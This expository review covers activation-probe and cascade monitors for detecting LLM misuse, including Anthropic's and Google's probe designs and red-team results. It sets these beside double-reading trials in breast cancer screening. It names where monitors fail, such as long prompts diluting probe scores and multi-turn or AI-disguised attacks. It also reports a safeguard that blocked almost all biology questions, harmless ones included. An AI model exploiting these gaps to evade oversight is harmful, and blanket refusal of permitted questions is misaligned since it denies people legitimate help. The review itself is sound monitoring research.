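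For a triage clinic, this suggests using a slower text monitor that reasons step by step as the second stage of a cascade, because some hazards depend on a combination of facts. Black stools are a warning sign in a patient taking ibuprofen but usually harmless in one taking iron tablets. A probe that responds to "black stools" would flag both patients, leaving the second stage to tell them apart. The clinic could test a probe for this weakness by writing pairs of messages that differ only in the medicine.

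Probes meant to predict a model's next action can fail in a similar way. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, activations from a Llama model identified the type of scenario almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for the model's future behaviour reached 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. Training on one type of scenario and testing on another gave no improvement in five of six combinations. If a model misbehaves more often in some scenarios than in others, a probe can score fairly well by recognising the scenario, but it will then flag both good and bad behaviour in the scenarios where misbehaviour is common.

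Erasing the probed direction, as Liu did, tests whether the behaviour depends on it. This matters less for flagging a problem than for repairing it, because a probe can flag a problem by detecting a side effect, as long as the two keep occurring together. Retraining the model could break that link, so if erasing the direction leaves the behaviour unchanged, the operator has more reason to retest the probe after every update.

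### Measuring what a probe adds

The most informative test of what a probe adds starts with a text classifier trained on the same labelled examples as the probe. The researcher sets the classifier's threshold and counts how many of the hazards it misses the probe catches. Suppose the classifier misses 20 of 100 hazards. One probe catches 90 of the 100, including 10 of the 20 that the classifier missed. Another catches only 70 of the 100, but these include 15 of the 20. The second probe adds more to the classifier, even though its sensitivity is lower and its AUROC might be too.

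A fair count needs two more comparisons. The first is with the text classifier alone, its threshold loosened until it raises as many false alarms as the pair does. Any second detector adds alarms, and a looser threshold would also catch more hazards, so the test is whether the pair still catches more. The second comparison is with a pair of text classifiers. Averaging two imperfect scores often reduces random error even if both detectors read the same text, which could explain some of the gains that McKenzie and colleagues found when they combined probes with text monitors.

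Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute*, ran something close to the first part of this test on lies and honest replies from four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They trained a small neural network on the text of the replies, then added the probabilities of the words, then the activations one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output. The labels stayed the same. Adding the first layer brought a crucial improvement, but adding more layers helped little. When the test included kinds of lie that were missing from the training data, more access did not always help. The activations therefore added to what these networks found in the text, but the networks had at most 30,000 parameters, and a fine-tuned language model might have found more in the same replies.

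*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tests monitoring for a property that the text doesn't state. Four models with 12 to 32 billion parameters read an anecdote and, after the user hinted at an answer, judged whether its writer had behaved wrongly. When a model agreed with the hint, the monitor had to decide whether the model would have answered differently without it. The monitor was a small set of added weights, switched on after the conversation ended, that could read the activations stored from it.

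For comparison, the researchers trained other monitors on activations from the same model as it reread an altered version of the conversation. These are the ranges of average AUROC across the four models.

| What the monitor could read | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original activations | 0.96–0.98 |
| Same words in a different chat format | 0.95–0.97 |
| Same conversation after an added instruction | 0.95–0.97 |
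| Paraphrased conversation | 0.87–0.91 |
| Only the model's confidence in its original answer | 0.92–0.96 |

The original activations consistently did better, but their advantage over the best altered version was never more than 0.014. An operator could therefore save the transcript and run the monitor later with little loss. Every monitor in the comparison still used the activations of the model it was judging, so the result doesn't show that a separate text classifier would do as well. However, Oldfield and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies in which predictors with access to activations did not consistently beat predictors that read only text.

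They also looked separately at conversations in which paraphrasing changed the answer the model gave without the hint, and therefore the correct label. These are probably borderline cases for the model. Every monitor did worse on them, but the one that read the original activations often had a larger lead, and the confidence measure's AUROC was up to 0.275 lower than on the other conversations. A small average gain can therefore hide a larger one on difficult cases, so a text classifier's misses should be counted separately.

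None of the studies in this section counted the cases that a trained text classifier missed and a probe caught. McKenzie and colleagues trained a probe and several text classifiers on the same labels, but reported how well the combinations did across all conversations. Tillman and Mossing combined a probe with an untrained monitor, and Sadhu and colleagues compared their probe with simple classifiers without examining the cases those classifiers missed. Li, Ma and Wang found small gains from adding activations to their error detector, but they also measured these across all cases.

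A clinic could run the full test on its own messages, but it would need to label many of them. If a text classifier misses 20 hazards and the probe catches ten of them, the 95% interval for the probe's catch rate on missed hazards runs from about 30% to 70%. Narrowing the interval to between 40% and 60% takes about 100 missed hazards. If 6% of messages contain a hazard and the classifier misses one hazard in five, physicians would have to label more than 8,000 messages to find that many.

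## Probe monitors in deployed language models

In January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published a paper on a probe monitor for a commercial model. In both designs, a probe screens all traffic and a language model reviews the cases the probe can't confidently classify. Anthropic's monitor is meant to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google's is meant to detect help with cyberattacks. The papers contain good evidence about how much compute a probe saves, but much less about how many dangerous messages it misses in live use.

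### How Anthropic's cascade scores a conversation

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are text classifiers trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules (a "constitution") about what the company's models may discuss. The original version checked prompts and answers separately. Constitutional Classifiers++ (Cunningham et al.) classifies each answer together with its prompt, because an answer can look harmless without the prompt.

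A linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model writes. If the probe's score stays below a threshold, the exchange passes. If the score crosses it, a text classifier fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system computes

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score,

using the raw scores, before the sigmoid function. Suppose the system blocks anything above zero and the probe's score is 2. If the classifier's score is −3, the final score is −0.25 and the exchange passes. If it is −1, the final score is 0.65 and the system blocks the exchange, although the classifier alone would have let it through. This is a little more flexible than requiring both checks to fire, since a confident probe can outvote a mildly doubtful classifier.

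When a monitor scores an answer while the model is still writing it, a single odd token can briefly raise the score. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over the latest 16 tokens. If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is about −1.4, which is too low to trigger the monitor. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, which requires storing only one number.

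The other problem is that each training example has one label for the whole exchange. Imagine two conversations that open with the same harmless chemistry question, after which one turns to weapons. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 on the shared opening, because the opening appears once with each label. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted the training error at each position t by

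weight = e^(score at t) / sum of e^(score) over all positions.

If the averaged scores at three positions are −4, 0 and 3, the weights are 0.1%, 4.7% and 95.2%. In a dangerous conversation, training therefore acts almost entirely on the passage that already scores highest, and the opening can keep its low score. In a harmless conversation, training acts mainly on the worst false alarm, which suits a system in which a single flag ends the answer. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of attacks that got through, and using both worked best. Reading every layer also helped. About 1.4% of attacks got past the probe that did so, and every smaller selection of layers did worse.

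The probe's training labels were graded scores from another classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, so the probe could copy that classifier's mistakes. Yes-or-no labels taken directly from the synthetic data worked about equally well, so using the classifier's scores probably did little harm. But both sets of labels come from the same rules and generated examples, so neither would include a kind of misuse that the rules don't cover.

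### Whether the probe and the classifier miss different attacks

Cunningham and colleagues compared detectors on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, people who try to break a system's safeguards so that its developers can fix them. None of these red-teamers had contributed training data. The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary conversations. The probe almost matched the Haiku classifier, and it let fewer attacks through than a text classifier about a third of the Haiku classifier's size. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, earlier work at Anthropic by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, reported that linear probes were comparable to a classifier 2% of the size of the main model.

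The lower correlation between probe and text classifier, mentioned earlier, comes from these exchanges. It is a Spearman rank correlation, which compares how two detectors rank the same exchanges. It equals 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. It can't show how many misses the detectors share, because it also falls when they rank the attacks they both catch in different orders.

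Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's let through far fewer attacks than using either alone, and fewer than averaging the two text classifiers' scores. Each combination again refused 0.1% of WildChat. This comparison holds false alarms constant and includes a pair of text classifiers, so it meets both conditions for a fair test of what a probe adds. It is the best evidence so far that a probe can catch attacks a trained text classifier misses.

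Cunningham and colleagues chose the mixing weight for each pair that let the fewest attacks through on the test set itself, which makes the result look better than it should. The effect is probably small, because equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier. More seriously, the text classifier used for comparison was weaker than the probe, and a better second text classifier might have closed the gap. As in McKenzie and colleagues' tests, the probe also read a larger model (here Claude Sonnet 4) than the text classifiers it was compared with, which may explain its advantage. Refusals were equal on ordinary conversations, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. A clinic can expect something similar with messages that sound alarming but aren't.

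### A month of live traffic

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the complete system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a "shadow deployment", which usually means that a system scores real traffic without acting on the result. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system's refusal rate was 0.05%. That is about 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals per million exchanges. About 99% of the probe's flags therefore led to no refusal and only added some computing.

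Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many of the refused exchanges were real attempts at misuse, so the positive predictive value is unknown. The system refused about one exchange in 2,000, so at most that share was refused by mistake. Nobody checked the exchanges that passed, so there is no similar limit on how many attempts at misuse the system missed.

The paper compares the system with three predecessors, none of which used a probe.

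| System | Compute, relative to the original design | Serious vulnerabilities found | Refusals in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

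The saving in compute is convincing, and the paper's other figures explain it. In the cascade of text classifiers, the small first classifier used about 77% of the compute. Replacing it with a probe that needs almost no compute would cut the total from 27.8% to about 6.4%. The probe also escalated 5.5% of traffic, compared with about 10% for the small classifier, which brings the total down to the 3.5% in the table. The probe can therefore account for the whole eightfold saving. The paper's headline fortyfold saving is measured against the single large classifier and includes gains from a newer classifier model and better engineering. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, puts the added compute at roughly 1% for a larger model, Claude Opus 4.

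The claim about refusals is weaker. Anthropic describes an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the 2025 paper on the original classifiers. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of that design, it refused 0.073% of live traffic. Measured from that rate, the drop is about a third. The two later systems without a probe refused less than the one with a probe. These rates come from the first week after each system went live, so the traffic differed and small gaps between them mean little. But nothing in the table suggests that adding the probe reduced refusals. The summary also calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, whereas the paper counts all refused queries.

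In the red-team tests, a serious vulnerability was a method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one such method, but none that worked on all eight questions. This is reassuring, but a single discovery can't establish that the final system is safer than the cascade of text classifiers. If both had the same underlying rate of vulnerabilities, red-teamers would find an average of 1.7 in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none almost half the time. Comparisons with the two oldest systems are even less reliable because Anthropic changed some of the questions and the rewards in between.

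### Why long inputs defeat a simple probe

Google's monitor reads the prompt before the model answers. Kramár and colleagues developed it on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepts prompts of about a million tokens. A dangerous request in such a prompt may take up only a few dozen tokens. The probe reads one layer, halfway through the model, and must combine the activations from all the tokens into a single score.

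The simplest way to combine a probe's token scores is to average them. Suppose a dangerous request is 100 tokens long and each of its tokens scores 5, while every other token scores −1. In a 200-token prompt the average is 2, and the probe flags it. In a 100,000-token prompt the average is −0.99, close to the −1 of a harmless prompt. In the Gemini tests, a probe that averaged its scores missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones.

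An attention probe learns which tokens to give more weight:

score = sum of e^(q·y)(v·y) / sum of e^(q·y).

Here y is a token's activation after a small neural network has transformed it, q determines the token's weight, and v determines its score. The full version adds up several such scores. The weighting helps less on long prompts. If each dangerous token has 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, 50 dangerous tokens weigh as much as 50,000 ordinary ones. They dominate a short prompt but make up only about 5% of the total weight in a prompt of 900,000 tokens. The attention probe missed 87.9% of long attacks when trained on short prompts. Kramár and colleagues at one point blame the probe's design for too many false alarms on long prompts, but it raised none in their results.

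Scoring a prompt by its highest-scoring token avoids dilution, but every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores too high, and the tokens are independent, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of setting off the alarm. One probe of this type caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise design that computes an attention-weighted average within every run of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages. This reduces the effect of a single stray token while still letting a short dangerous passage stand out. The table compares the design with other probes and with three Gemini models prompted to classify the text. The test error in the last column combines the error rates shown with several others.

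| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, simple average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
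| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% | 0.2% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

Like probes, the smallest Gemini model struggled with long inputs, missing more than half of the long attacks. Training on long prompts also fixed the problem for the attention probe, but at 22 times the training cost.

Anthropic's probe also uses a running average, but the poor result for that method in the table may not apply to it because the probes were trained differently. Kramár and colleagues trained theirs with simple averages and switched to running averages only when using it, while Cunningham and colleagues trained Anthropic's with the running average and penalised isolated false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues also cut their test conversations off at 20,000 tokens, so their comparison of detectors doesn't cover lengths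 like those in the Gemini tests.

A clinic that screens 40-word messages can probably use a simple probe. Kramár and colleagues report a median AUROC of 0.951 for logistic regression and 0.983 for an attention probe on a group of public classification tasks that don't involve a change in prompt length. A clinic that adds years of medical records to each prompt should test its probe on prompts of that length.

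### How Google weighed misses against false alarms

Kramár and colleagues set thresholds and ranked detectors using a weighted average of the error rates on different datasets. They gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks.

It may seem odd for a safety monitor to weight false alarms ten times as heavily as misses, but these weights apply to rates, and harmless prompts are far more common than attacks. The expected cost per prompt is

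base rate × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate × cost of a false alarm.

If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, Google's weights imply that a missed attack is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The triage clinic has a base rate of 6% and, in the earlier example, considers a missed hazard 16 times as bad as a false alarm. It should therefore weight its miss rate and false-alarm rate almost equally, since 0.06 × 16 = 0.96 and 0.94 × 1 = 0.94. If the clinic copied Google's weights, its threshold would be far too high.

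By this measure the selected probe did slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro and better than Flash Lite, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The ranking depends on the weights, though. Kramár and colleagues originally gave misses a weight of 1 but raised it because the probes were missing too many attacks. Under the original weights, the selected probe had a test error of 0.88%, lower than Pro's 0.94% and Flash's 1.32%. The researchers could reset the probe's threshold to suit the new weights, while the Gemini classifiers answered only yes or no.

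The separate error rates are a better guide than the totals, because a probe that looks almost as good as a language model on average can still be much worse when someone is trying to hide an attack. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, compared with 14% for Flash. When an AI had disguised the harmful request, the probe missed 42% and Flash 21%. Applying the stated weights to the listed rates gives totals of about 3.1% for Flash and 4.2% for the selected probe, higher than the published figures, so the calculation may include some further weighting.

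### What the language model adds to the probe

In Google's cascade, a prompted Gemini model decides only the cases where the probe's score falls between two thresholds. When about 8% of prompts went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade had a lower test error than either the probe or Flash alone. An appendix gives this share as about 3% for what appears to be the same setting. At another setting, the cascade matched or beat Flash at around a fiftieth of its cost.

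The error began to rise again when more than the best share of prompts were sent to Flash. If Flash had been right whenever it disagreed with the probe, sending it more prompts could not have raised the error. So on some prompts where the probe was very confident, the probe was right and Flash was wrong. This is more direct evidence that the two make different errors than a correlation between their scores. It is still uncertain, because the confidence intervals overlap at most settings and Kramár and colleagues plotted the curve by trying different thresholds on the test data.

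Google's design acts on a very high probe score without running a second model, which saves computation but relies on false alarms being rare at that score. In Anthropic's design, a text classifier reads every flagged exchange before the system refuses anything. Anthropic's design is safer for a clinic where false alarms could harm patients, and if only a few percent of exchanges are escalated, it adds little computation.

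Kramár and colleagues say that their findings informed the probes Google has since deployed in Gemini. They do not report error rates from live use or the share of real prompts that the probes flag or block. Their harmless test prompts included samples of real traffic, which makes the false alarm rates more believable than invented examples would. Experts collected some of the attacks and the researchers generated the others, and real attackers may behave differently.

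### What a flag triggers in current systems

Anthropic has since used the same arrangement for cybersecurity. According to its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5, a probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a trained language-model classifier. The probe's and classifier's results together determine whether the exchange is blocked. On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to an older, less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at the time). Anthropic weighted the training data towards long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse.

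A false alarm does less harm if the flagged request goes to a weaker model than if it is refused, so the operator can set a lower threshold. Rerouting still lowers performance on flagged requests. Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests because the classifiers flag requests throughout them. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that independent testers could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

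When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions, including harmless ones, because it judged that a missed case could be catastrophic. In August the company retrained the classifier on more detailed rules. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in tests. Requests to interpret lab results or understand symptoms should now get through more often. A misuse monitor can therefore affect the patients a triage monitor is meant to protect, because someone who asks about black stools may get an answer from a weaker model. Anthropic describes these safeguards as classifiers and doesn't mention a probe, so the 85% reduction is evidence about retraining a monitor, not about using activations.

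Classifiers also need updating when someone finds a way to bypass them. Fable 5 returned to service in July, after a reported bypass had prompted US export controls, with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). Probes need additional upkeep because their weights are fitted to the activations of one version of one model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) notes that researchers usually test a probe on the model it was built for and have not systematically checked whether it stays reliable after routine updates. A text classifier can still read the new model's answers, although its error rates may also shift.

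Cunningham and colleagues describe cascades at OpenAI that begin with a fast text classifier rather than a probe. The classifier checks whether a conversation concerns a topic such as biology, and only those conversations go to a second classifier that uses more compute. *AASE* (2026) proposes using flags from probes to stop an AI agent before it acts, and reports benchmark tests on seven models.

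### Where people come in

In all these designs, the immediate response to a flag is automatic: a second classifier reads the exchange, the system refuses, or a weaker model answers. Anthropic uses a different method to send some cases to human reviewers. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude receives a short instruction after each response to assess the conversation. Its assessment names the type of harm and gives a priority score for human review. This method is not a probe, since Claude writes its verdict in words, but like a probe it saves computation by reusing work the model has already done.

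On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment, which runs after the answer and leaves it unchanged, flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so a harmful conversation that both overlooked doesn't count as a miss. A 1% false alarm rate would produce about 10,000 false flags per million harmless conversations, so reviewers need a priority score. Zhang and colleagues report that the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, which makes it useful as a second signal.

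The success of machine cascades is weak evidence of how a clinic's nurses would respond to flags. Anthropic's second-stage classifier applies the same standard to its 55,000th exchange as to its first, even though about 99% of the exchanges it receives need no blocking. If a clinic's probe flagged 5.5% of messages, a nurse would receive 55 flags per 1,000 messages, a manageable number. But if 99% of those flags needed no action, there would be only one real hazard in roughly every 2,000 messages, and the nurse might well stop reading carefully before reaching it.

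## Trials of second readers and forced stops in medicine

Radiologists who read screening mammograms face much the same problem as a nurse who reviews a probe's flags, because nearly everyone they check is healthy. In England, fewer than nine in every 1,000 women screened are found to have cancer. European programmes normally have two people read each mammogram, so their records show what a second reader adds. Recent trials have replaced one reader with software, or used software to decide which mammograms need two readers.

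### What a second reader adds

Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2018), in *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening*, analysed a year of records from 33 English centres, covering 805,206 women. The first reader wanted to recall 4.76% of them for further tests. Recalling every woman either reader flagged would have raised the rate to 6.19%. The centres instead sent disagreements to arbitration, and the final rate was 4.08%, lower than the first reader's alone.

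Of the 7,055 cancers detected, 627 were in women whom only the second reader had wanted to recall. That is one extra cancer for about every 1,280 women screened. The second reader alone wanted to recall 11,562 women, and about one in 18 of them was diagnosed with cancer, compared with one in six of those the first reader wanted to recall. Arbitration removed many of the second reader's false alarms before the women heard about them. It may also have dismissed some real cancers, which these figures can't show.

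A Dutch programme found about as many extra cancers, but recalls rose. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, report that the second reader raised detection from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 women and recalls from 3.0% to 3.6%. They contrast their programme with others that settle disagreements by consensus and arbitration. The rule for disagreements probably explains much of the difference in recalls between the two countries, though they differ in other ways.

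The extra cancers found in England were smaller than the rest, and more of them were still confined to the milk ducts. Finding such a cancer early may save a life, but some would never have caused trouble, and treating those only does harm. Because of this problem, called overdiagnosis, the number of cancers found can exaggerate the benefit of a second reader.

The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) pooled older studies that compared double reading with single reading. Two readers found 8% more cancers than one, and 22% fewer cancers were diagnosed between screening rounds. The expert panel noted that a second reader helped more when the readers were less experienced. When both readers read at least 5,000 mammograms a year, double reading increased recalls and false alarms.

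### Hiding the first opinion from the second reader

In a review of this evidence, Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2020), in *Double reading in breast cancer screening*, concluded that the effect depends on how the programme combines the two decisions and on whether the readers are blinded, meaning that they can't see each other's decisions. Klompenhouwer and colleagues examined both in the southern Netherlands. Their programme recalled every woman about whom the readers disagreed. In follow-up work, a third reader looked back at the disagreements and decided which women to recall. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, give these results:

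| Second reader | Rule for disagreements | Recall rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded | Recall | 3.3% | 83.1% |
| Not blinded | Recall | 2.9% | 75.5% |
| Blinded | Third reader decides | 2.2% | 76% |
| Not blinded | Third reader decides | 2.3% | 72.7% |

Blinding raised sensitivity by almost 8 points when every disagreement led to a recall, but by only about 3 points when a third reader settled the disagreement. With blinded readers, the third reader prevented one in three recalls but lowered sensitivity by 7 points. The nurse in the earlier worked example missed real hazards in the same way.

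Cooper and colleagues then studied 1.1 million women at 43 English centres, all of which used arbitration. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman, second readers disagreed 38.6% of the time if they were blinded and 33.0% of the time if they could see the first decision. When the first reader saw nothing wrong, blinding barely changed how often the second reader wanted a recall. Second readers therefore seem to have copied decisions to recall but not decisions to clear, perhaps because clearing a woman is so common that it carries little information. When a second reader copies a recall decision, the two readers agree, so the case usually skips arbitration and the woman comes back for tests.

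The effect on patients is less certain. The final recall rate was 3.96% with blinding versus 4.16% without, and 22.1% of recalled women had cancer versus 20.6%. Sensitivity was about 82.5% either way. But the centres were not randomly assigned, and first readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded (5.09% versus 5.35%). The first reader decides before the second, so copying can't explain that difference, and the centres themselves may have differed. Six centres that used both methods had similar results, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

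### One reader with software against two readers

The evidence was discouraging when researchers first asked whether software could replace the second reader. Taylor and Potts (2008) pooled studies of both arrangements and found that a second human reader with arbitration increased the number of cancers found and reduced recalls. Adding computer-aided detection (CAD) increased recalls by about 10%, without a clear increase in cancers found.

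The CADET II trial directly tested replacing the second reader with computer-aided detection (CAD). Gilbert and colleagues (2008), in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, randomly assigned 31,057 women at three English centres to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both, in a ratio of 1:1:28. Nearly all the films were therefore read both ways, so the researchers could compare the decisions on the same women. The two small groups presumably kept readers from assuming that someone else would always check the same film.

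Among the women whose films were read both ways, double reading found 199 of 227 cancers and the single reader with CAD found 198. The recall rates were 3.4% and 3.9% respectively, so the single reader recalled roughly 150 more women. The software may not account for all of the extra recalls. According to NEJM Clinician, a third reader or a pair of readers settled disagreements in double reading, and arbitration can remove many false alarms, as it did in the English records.

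The two arrangements found nearly the same number of cancers, but each missed some that the other found. The 227 cancers are those that at least one arrangement found, so both must have found 170, double reading alone 29, and the single reader with CAD alone 28. Cancers that both missed don't appear in the data, so the published sensitivities of about 87% are too high and the trial can't measure the joint miss rate.

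### AI as an independent reader

In ScreenTrustCAD, unlike in CADET II, the software gave its own verdict on the whole examination. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes the trial, in which two radiologists and an AI system read the mammograms of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. None of the three could see the others' verdicts. If any of them found something suspicious, two radiologists discussed the case with all the AI's results available and decided whether to recall the woman.

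Because every woman had all three readings, the researchers could work out what each combination of readers would have led to.

| First-stage readers | Sent to discussion | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

Replacing one of the two radiologists with AI found 11 more cancers and led to 73 fewer recalls. It also sent more cases to discussion, but this added little work compared with the 55,581 readings it saved. Keeping both radiologists and adding AI is closer to using a probe to flag cases for a further check. This found 19 more cancers than the radiologists alone, but also led to 87 more recalls and 1,898 more discussions, or about 100 more discussions per extra cancer. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted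 screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes this use in practice, with AI as an additional reader that could send cases to further review after standard double reading.

Subtracting the rows of the table from one another shows how the radiologists in the discussions treated flags from different sources.

| Who flagged the examination | Examinations | Recalled | Cancers found |
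|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,898 | 87 (5%) | 19 |
| One or both radiologists, but not AI | 2,840 | 855 (30%) | 23 |
| AI and at least one radiologist | 1,264 | 774 (61%) | 227 |

The radiologists dismissed 95% of the flags that came from the AI alone. Of the women they recalled on such a flag, 22% had cancer, compared with 3% of those recalled on a single radiologist's flag alone. They apparently wanted much stronger evidence before acting on an AI flag than on a colleague's. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that knowing two radiologists had found nothing made them more likely to dismiss the AI's flags. Some of the difference may be justified, since a woman's symptoms can be a reason to recall her and the software reads only the images. But some of the 1,811 AI flags they dismissed may have been cancers, and the researchers planned to follow the women for 23 months to find out.

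A nurse might discount a probe's flag in the same way if the model's draft looks sensible and a colleague has already approved it. Hiding the draft and the approval until the nurse has judged the message would help, but the nurse would have to judge it without some useful information.

ScreenTrustCAD also shows how hard it is to set a threshold in advance. Dembrower and colleagues chose theirs using older mammograms from two Stockholm hospitals, aiming for one radiologist and AI to find 2% more cancers than two radiologists. The gain in the trial was larger, at 4% according to the main results, although one passage of the paper gives 6%. But one radiologist and AI also flagged more women without cancer than two radiologists did (4,711 versus 3,854), and these women had to be filtered out in the discussions.

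### Sorting and marking in MASAI

In the Swedish MASAI trial, reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard double reading without AI or to a procedure in which AI software first scored the examination from 1 to 10. The score determined how many radiologists read the examination. Two read the 7.2% that scored 10, and one read the rest.

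The software also marked suspicious places on examinations that scored 8 or higher. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but could see the marks only after finishing their own search. This order gives some protection against automation bias, because radiologists form an opinion before seeing the marks. For about the top 1% of scores, they were told to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously a false positive.

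*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results after two years of follow-up. The table combines these results with the earlier report and with case counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
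| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In a randomised trial, radiologists who had a second signal did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers than those without one, with almost no increase in false alarms. Few other second signals have performed as well in randomised trials.

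It is unclear which part of the procedure produced the benefit. The score determined the number of readers, but it also gave each reader an indication of risk. Hernström and colleagues intended it to make radiologists more cautious about recalling women with low scores and readier to recall those with high ones, which is the shift in threshold that signal detection theory recommends. The marks pointed to places the reader might have overlooked, and the instruction about the highest scores encouraged recall. The comparison group had none of these things. Separating their effects would require at least two more groups, one in which AI only sorted the examinations and one in which it only marked them.

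Removing the second reader for more than nine in ten women should, by itself, have led to more missed cancers. It is still reasonable to infer that something else in the procedure more than made up for this, whether it was the marks, the readers' knowledge of the score or the instruction to recall. A clinic that copied only the sorting, by having nurses read unflagged messages less carefully, could not expect the same result.

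Practice may have mattered too. The gain in cancers found was 20% among the first 80,000 women, so it must have been more than 50% among the remaining quarter of the women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists had learned to work with the software and trust it. Chance could also explain much of the increase, because there were so few cancers in that last quarter.

### Why interval cancers are a better test

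An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a normal screening result, before the next round or within two years. These cancers are typically more aggressive, and their number is the closest available measure of how many cancers screening misses. A programme can raise the number of cancers it finds by detecting harmless ones, but it can lower the number of interval cancers only by finding dangerous cancers in time.

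ScreenTrustCAD couldn't use this test to compare its combinations of readers. If only the second radiologist spotted a cancer, the woman was treated, so the cancer couldn't show up later as one that the first radiologist and the AI had missed. MASAI could use the test because each woman went through only one of the two procedures.

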